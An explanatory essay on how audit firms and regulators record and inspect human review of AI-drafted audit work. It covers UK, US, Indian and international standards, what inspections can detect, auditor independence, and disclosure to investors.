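ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires the audit file to show who reviewed the work, when, and to what extent. The American equivalent, AS 1215, requires the reviewer's name and the date. Under both standards, the file must also be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The US standard for private company audits has the same requirement, and CalCPA, California's professional body for accountants, advises that a generic note that the team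 used an AI tool does not meet it.

A paper can pass this test even if the person who signed it did not read it. Suppose a company's largest customer owes it £3 million. An AI tool drafts a paper concluding that the customer will pay, because it has always paid on time. A manager then reviews the paper. The table compares two records of that review.

| | A signature | A record an outsider can test |
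|---|---|---|
| What the manager saw | "Reviewed" | The tool's draft of 14 January, the customer's account and the bank receipts |
| What the manager compared | "Agreed to support" | Six payments listed in the draft with six bank receipts |
| What the manager challenged | Blank | The draft calls the payments prompt, but the last two came 40 days late |
| What changed | Blank | The company's credit manager confirmed that the customer had asked for more time, and the team proposed an allowance of £900,000 |

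An inspector can open the same six receipts and check the dates. The proposed allowance is also hard to fake because the team would have discussed it with the company.

Most AI outputs are right, so most honest reviews change nothing, and the main evidence of the review is the record of what the manager compared. An inspector can learn more by looking at many reviews together. If a tool makes an error in 5% of papers and reviewers catch 40% of the errors, a manager who reviews 200 papers should correct about four. The chance of correcting none is under 2%, so a manager with no corrections probably reads less carefully than the firm assumes.

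An inspector who wants to count corrections needs the tool's original drafts. ISA 230's guidance lets auditors discard superseded drafts, which is sensible for a junior's rough notes. But the AI's original draft is the best evidence that someone later corrected it, so firms would do well to keep these drafts in the tool's log.

People can also invent records. In 2022, a UK tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million after staff gave FRC inspectors false information about two audits, including meeting minutes created during an inspection. AI makes this easier, because a tool that can draft a paper on a customer's debts can also draft a convincing account of reviewing it. Automatic logs of which documents a reviewer opened, and when, are harder to invent, but they don't prove that anyone read the documents, and reviewers who know about the log can click through the pages. An inspector may learn more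 by asking the manager to explain the £900,000 without looking at the file.

### What the FRC wants on the audit file

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) explains what UK firms should record about AI tools, but adds no requirements to the existing standards. For tools that carry out audit procedures, such as picking out risky ledger entries, it divides the record between the audit file and the firm's central files.

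| Subject | On the audit file | In central files |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | A brief description, its purpose, the version, and the team's settings, data and prompts | The choice of model, how the firm developed it, and when the firm approved and retired each version |
| Suitability | Why the tool suited this audit, and how the team made sure the data was complete and accurate | The criteria for using the tool |
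| Approval | Evidence that the central team approved it for this audit | The certification steps and tests, and any approval that covers every audit |
| Output | How the team used it to reach a conclusion or plan further work | Training on interpreting it and on avoiding automation bias |

The FRC expects firms to keep more of the record centrally for tools they use more widely. If software prevents teams from opening any version but the latest approved one, the firm can document that control centrally and leave the version number out of the audit file.

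The list has no separate entry for the human review. An account of how the team used the output could describe the review, but it could also say only that the team considered the summary when assessing risk. Under the FRC's 2026 guidance on risk, human review is a safeguard that can justify using a less accurate tool, so a firm that relies on it should want evidence that it works.

The FRC expects less documentation for tools that only support the work, such as those that draft working papers or look for gaps in them. A team may not need to mention these tools on the file if an experienced auditor could understand the audit without knowing about them. An inspector could therefore read a working paper without knowing that AI drafted it. This division was reasonable in June 2025, but some agents now gather evidence, draft the paper and propose the conclusion. The drafting can't easily be separated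 from the audit procedure in such a system, so it is safer to document all of the agent's work.

Tools from outside vendors leave further gaps in the records. The FRC accepts that a firm may not be able to get the full history of a vendor's tool and may have to rely on independent assurance that the tool works. Some tools change continuously and have no version numbers. For these, the firm should document how it makes sure the tool remains suitable, but an inspector may not be able to rerun the model the audit team used.

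### A record of a challenge

The FRC's guidance gives an example of what a good record could contain. In it, a hypothetical firm auditing a retailer uses a tool to find journal entries that might be fraudulent. The tool combines fixed rules, such as flagging unusual pairs of accounts, with a model that looks for entries unlike the rest. It shows which features made each entry stand out.

The model flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team checks them and finds that the values are correct. This means the unflagged entries with the same description may be the unusual ones, and the model may have sorted the whole group badly. The team therefore checks those entries too, which a careless reviewer would not do, and finds that they are genuine transactions to which someone has given the wrong description.

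The team records why it concluded that none of the entries was fraudulent and why it believes the wrong descriptions are limited to this group. An inspector can test both claims. The firm's method makes such records more likely because it requires auditors to understand why it was reasonable for the model to flag each entry.

### The cost of a fuller record

The FRC warns that excessive documentation takes time away from work that would do more for audit quality. In the hypothetical audit with 400 AI-written papers, 20 of them containing a serious error, a six-minute note on each review would take 40 hours. In that time, the team could carry out 53 more full reviews at 45 minutes each, which would find about two of the serious errors. Writing a note on every paper is worthwhile only if it makes reviewers careful enough to find at least that many more, or if the firm values the evidence for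 other reasons. Notes on only the 40 papers with the most important judgements would take four hours.

The FRC also lets auditors document a tool in less detail when they check its output thoroughly. For example, if a team uses a language model to research a company and checks every statement against its cited source, the file may need to contain less about the tool. The record of the checking then matters more, because the team is relying on the sources rather than the tool.

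Firms also have to decide how long to keep central records. In September 2026, the PCAOB cut the retention period for quality control documents from seven years to five, but firms must keep US audit files for seven years. In the sixth year, an audit file could refer to a version of a tool after the firm has thrown away that version's test results, unless the firm treats those results as part of the audit records.

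### What inspectors look at

Inspectors examine individual audits and the firm-wide systems behind them. The FRC's annual review of audit quality (2026) covers both. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 issuers, and at least once every three years if they audit 100 or fewer. Its inspectors choose some audits by risk and others at random. They concentrate on a few areas of each audit, read the papers and question the team.

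This method is good at exposing weak evidence in a single audit but poor at finding a fault that a tool repeats in a small share of many audits. In the invented case of the missed price-protection clauses, the fault affected 31 of 400 audits. If inspectors pick 15 of the 400 at random, examine revenue in 70% of those, and notice a missing clause 40% of the time, they have about a 28% chance of finding at least one of the 31. If they do find one, it will look like a lapse by that team, because nothing in the file shows that 30 other audits have the same gap.

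Inspectors of the firm's systems can cover all 400 audits through one set of central records, including the certification tests, the complaints and the list of updates. But they may read a thorough certification report without realising that all the test contracts came from companies without distributors. They also can't tell from a policy requiring careful review whether anyone follows it at 11 p.m. the night before a deadline.

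Inspectors can cover some of these gaps by tracing cases in both directions. They can take ten faults from the tool owner's log and check whether the firm corrected the affected audits. They can also take ten audits in which a reviewer corrected an AI draft and check whether the fault was logged. If only two of those ten faults are in the log, the firm is failing to record most of the faults its reviewers find.

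The PCAOB aims to examine individual audit files less and firms' quality control systems more, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined the overhaul in June, as Cohn reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). This approach suits shared AI tools, whose faults are easier to find centrally. But inspectors would have fewer chances to see whether auditors really challenge the tools' output, so the files they still choose should include some that relied heavily on AI.

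The shift could also make findings less public. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control confidential if the firm addresses them to the regulator's satisfaction within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix a faulty tool, but investors and other firms that use the same tool may never learn of the fault.

### What inspections have shown so far

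There is little public inspection evidence on AI, partly because the FRC has seen only limited use of generative AI on audits. Most of this evidence concerns how firms manage their tools, as in the FRC's 2025 review of the six largest UK firms. ICAEW's *Why data analytics is crucial in improving audit quality* (2026) cites a finding from the FRC's 2026 annual review that data analytics helps firms carry out more effective, risk-focused audits, but data analytics is an older and more predictable technology.

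In July 2024, PCAOB staff published a summary of their conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. Firms were using it mainly for administration and research at the time. The staff were gathering information, not inspecting audits, and the tools have changed greatly since.

None of this evidence measures how often reviewers miss AI errors. It is also too early to find it very reassuring, because inspection reports typically appear a year or more after the end of the financial year they cover. Many of the agents that firms launched in 2026 will be used on audits that inspectors have not yet examined.

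### Where the regulators differ

India's National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA) issued its first guidance on AI in audits in August 2026. Like the FRC, it holds auditors responsible whatever tool they use. According to the Financial Express, NFRA also warns that indiscriminate or excessive reliance on a machine's output may itself breach the duties of competence, judgement and due care. An auditor who wants to show that their reliance was not excessive will need a record of what they checked.

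NFRA is also stricter than the FRC about vendors. It tells firms not to rely on a vendor's accuracy claims without evaluating the tool independently, or to treat the vendor's terms of service as a substitute for protecting client data. The FRC is more willing to let a firm rely on an outside assurance opinion when the vendor won't share details. NFRA's approach protects firms better against misleading vendor claims, but a small firm may not have the staff to evaluate tools itself. NFRA does allow lighter checks for a low-risk tool, such as one for translation, than for an agent that selects and tests audit samples.

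The IAASB has chosen to explain its existing standards in stages. It held eight roundtables in late 2025 with more than 240 participants, according to its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that participants regarded the standards as a strong foundation but wanted more practical help in applying them. The IAASB published the first of four guides on 11 November 2026, covering what counts as an AI tool, the stages of a tool's life, who is responsible for quality, and how to assess the risks.

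The IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* sets out the timetable for the remaining guides. A guide to what firms should do before releasing a tool is due in January or February 2027, the guide to overseeing tools on individual audits in spring, and the guide to monitoring tools and fixing their faults after release in July or August. None of the guides will be binding. Their order follows the life of a tool, but firms already use tools in audits and need the last two guides now.

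### The FRC's warning about independence

An outsider may also want to know what the auditor passed on to the company. The FRC's November 2026 guidance covers sharing AI insights with audited companies and giving them access to the technology. The FRC wrote the guidance because auditors had asked for help applying its ethical rules, and the guidance added no new ones.

Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, lists four threats from the guidance. A management threat arises if the insights draw the auditor into helping run the company, and a self-review threat arises if the auditor later has to audit the results of its own advice. A self-interest threat arises if the auditor seems to be showing off its technology as a "basis for winning future work". Regular insights on subjects unrelated to the audit can create a familiarity threat, because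 a reasonable outsider may think the auditor is too close to management.

Suppose an auditor's tool finds that a company has paid 30 invoices twice. If this reveals a significant weakness in internal control, auditing standards require the auditor to tell the directors, and the FRC does not consider this a threat to the auditor's independence. If the tool also finds that the company could get better prices by combining its orders, telling the purchasing manager is closer to consultancy. The auditor's independence would be at greater risk if the company then redesigned its purchasing system around the analysis and the auditor tested that system the next year.

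The FRC doesn't expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight, which is practical because an AI tool might produce hundreds. But the familiarity threat depends on how often the auditor offers unrelated advice, and nobody can judge that if the file doesn't record it. A short list of the insights shared, with dates and recipients, would be enough in most cases.

### The firm's annual verdict on itself

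QC 1000 requires firms to evaluate their quality control system each year and report the evaluation on Form QC, and key people at the firm must certify it, according to GRIP's *SEC approves new PCAOB Quality Control Standard QC 1000*. The certification attaches their names to a conclusion about the whole system, including the controls over AI tools, while an audit report attaches a name to a single audit.

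The PCAOB originally fixed the evaluation date at 30 September, but the September 2026 amendments let each firm choose its own. The amendments also bring the possible conclusions closer to those in other standards, such as ISQM 1. Under ISQM 1, a firm can conclude that its system gives reasonable assurance, that it does so except for particular deficiencies, or that it does not.

Form QC is confidential, so the PCAOB can use it to plan inspections but investors can't read it. Its accuracy also depends on the firm's own monitoring, so a firm that has never tested how many AI errors its reviewers catch could sincerely conclude that its system works.

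### The abandoned outside reviewer

The original QC 1000 would have required firms that audited more than 100 issuers to have an External QC Function, in which one or more people able to exercise independent judgement would evaluate the main judgements behind the annual conclusion. The September 2026 amendments removed this requirement, and Bramwell reported the SEC's approval in November. The requirement therefore never came into force, and there is no record of how well it would have worked.

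Audit firms and the US Chamber of Commerce had opposed it since 2024, arguing that the PCAOB had not properly put the idea forward in its 2022 proposal. Some firms later had trouble finding qualified people. Ho reports a more fundamental objection from Logothetis, that the reviewer would have reasons to keep the firm happy because the firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove them. He said a real safeguard would need independent control over the appointment, which is difficult to arrange for a private firm. He added that firms can still choose to hire an outside reviewer.

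Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, thought some form of independent challenge was critical. He thought the PCAOB had underestimated the benefits by ignoring private equity's growing investment in accounting firms. He also thought it had overestimated the costs by comparing the reviewer to a director at an S&P 500 company or an independent non-executive at a UK audit firm, although the reviewer's duties would have been much narrower.

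Board member George Botic voted for the amendments as a whole but regretted this part. The board had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 issuers, and he doubted that the cost or difficulty would be significant for them.

Logothetis is right that a reviewer whom the firm can dismiss is a weak check. But companies also pay their own auditors, and lawmakers have responded by having audit committees appoint auditors and by subjecting auditors to inspection, rather than by giving up on audits. Botic's narrower version seems better for AI, because the five firms can best afford a reviewer and a fault in one of their tools could affect hundreds of audits. Even a reviewer with little power could have asked whether the firm had measured its human review. The PCAOB can still ask this itself, and its planned focus on quality control gives it a good opportunity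 to do so.

### What investors think and what firms disclose

In a survey of investors by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a UK research body, 15% had limited or no confidence in how auditors use AI, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Grant Thornton* (2026), a Greek press report. Their main concerns included AI hallucinations and weaker professional scepticism.

The press report doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question, and both affect what the figure means. If respondents were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 26% with 60 respondents and from about 12% to 18% with 600. The other 85% may not all be confident, since some may have chosen a neutral answer or had no opinion. Even a large, well-designed survey would measure only impressions, because investors can't see the reviews they are asked to trust.

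Investors can learn little more from firms' public statements. KPMG has described what people did in Project Exponential, and Cath Burnet called their involvement "critical", The Irish Times reported. In ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026), EY's Richard Harrison explained how the firm keeps people in the loop. Such accounts can show where people take part but not how many errors they catch.

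UK firms that audit listed companies must also publish an annual transparency report, which describes their quality control system and includes a statement on its effectiveness. They don't have to give error rates for AI tools or detection rates for reviewers, and audit reports don't have to mention AI.

A firm has good commercial reasons not to be the first to publish such figures. If it disclosed that its reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted omissions, it might look worse than a competitor that had never run the test. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by having every large firm run the same test and publishing the results together. Until then, an audit committee can ask its own auditor for the figures before reappointing it, and can take into account whether the auditor has any.
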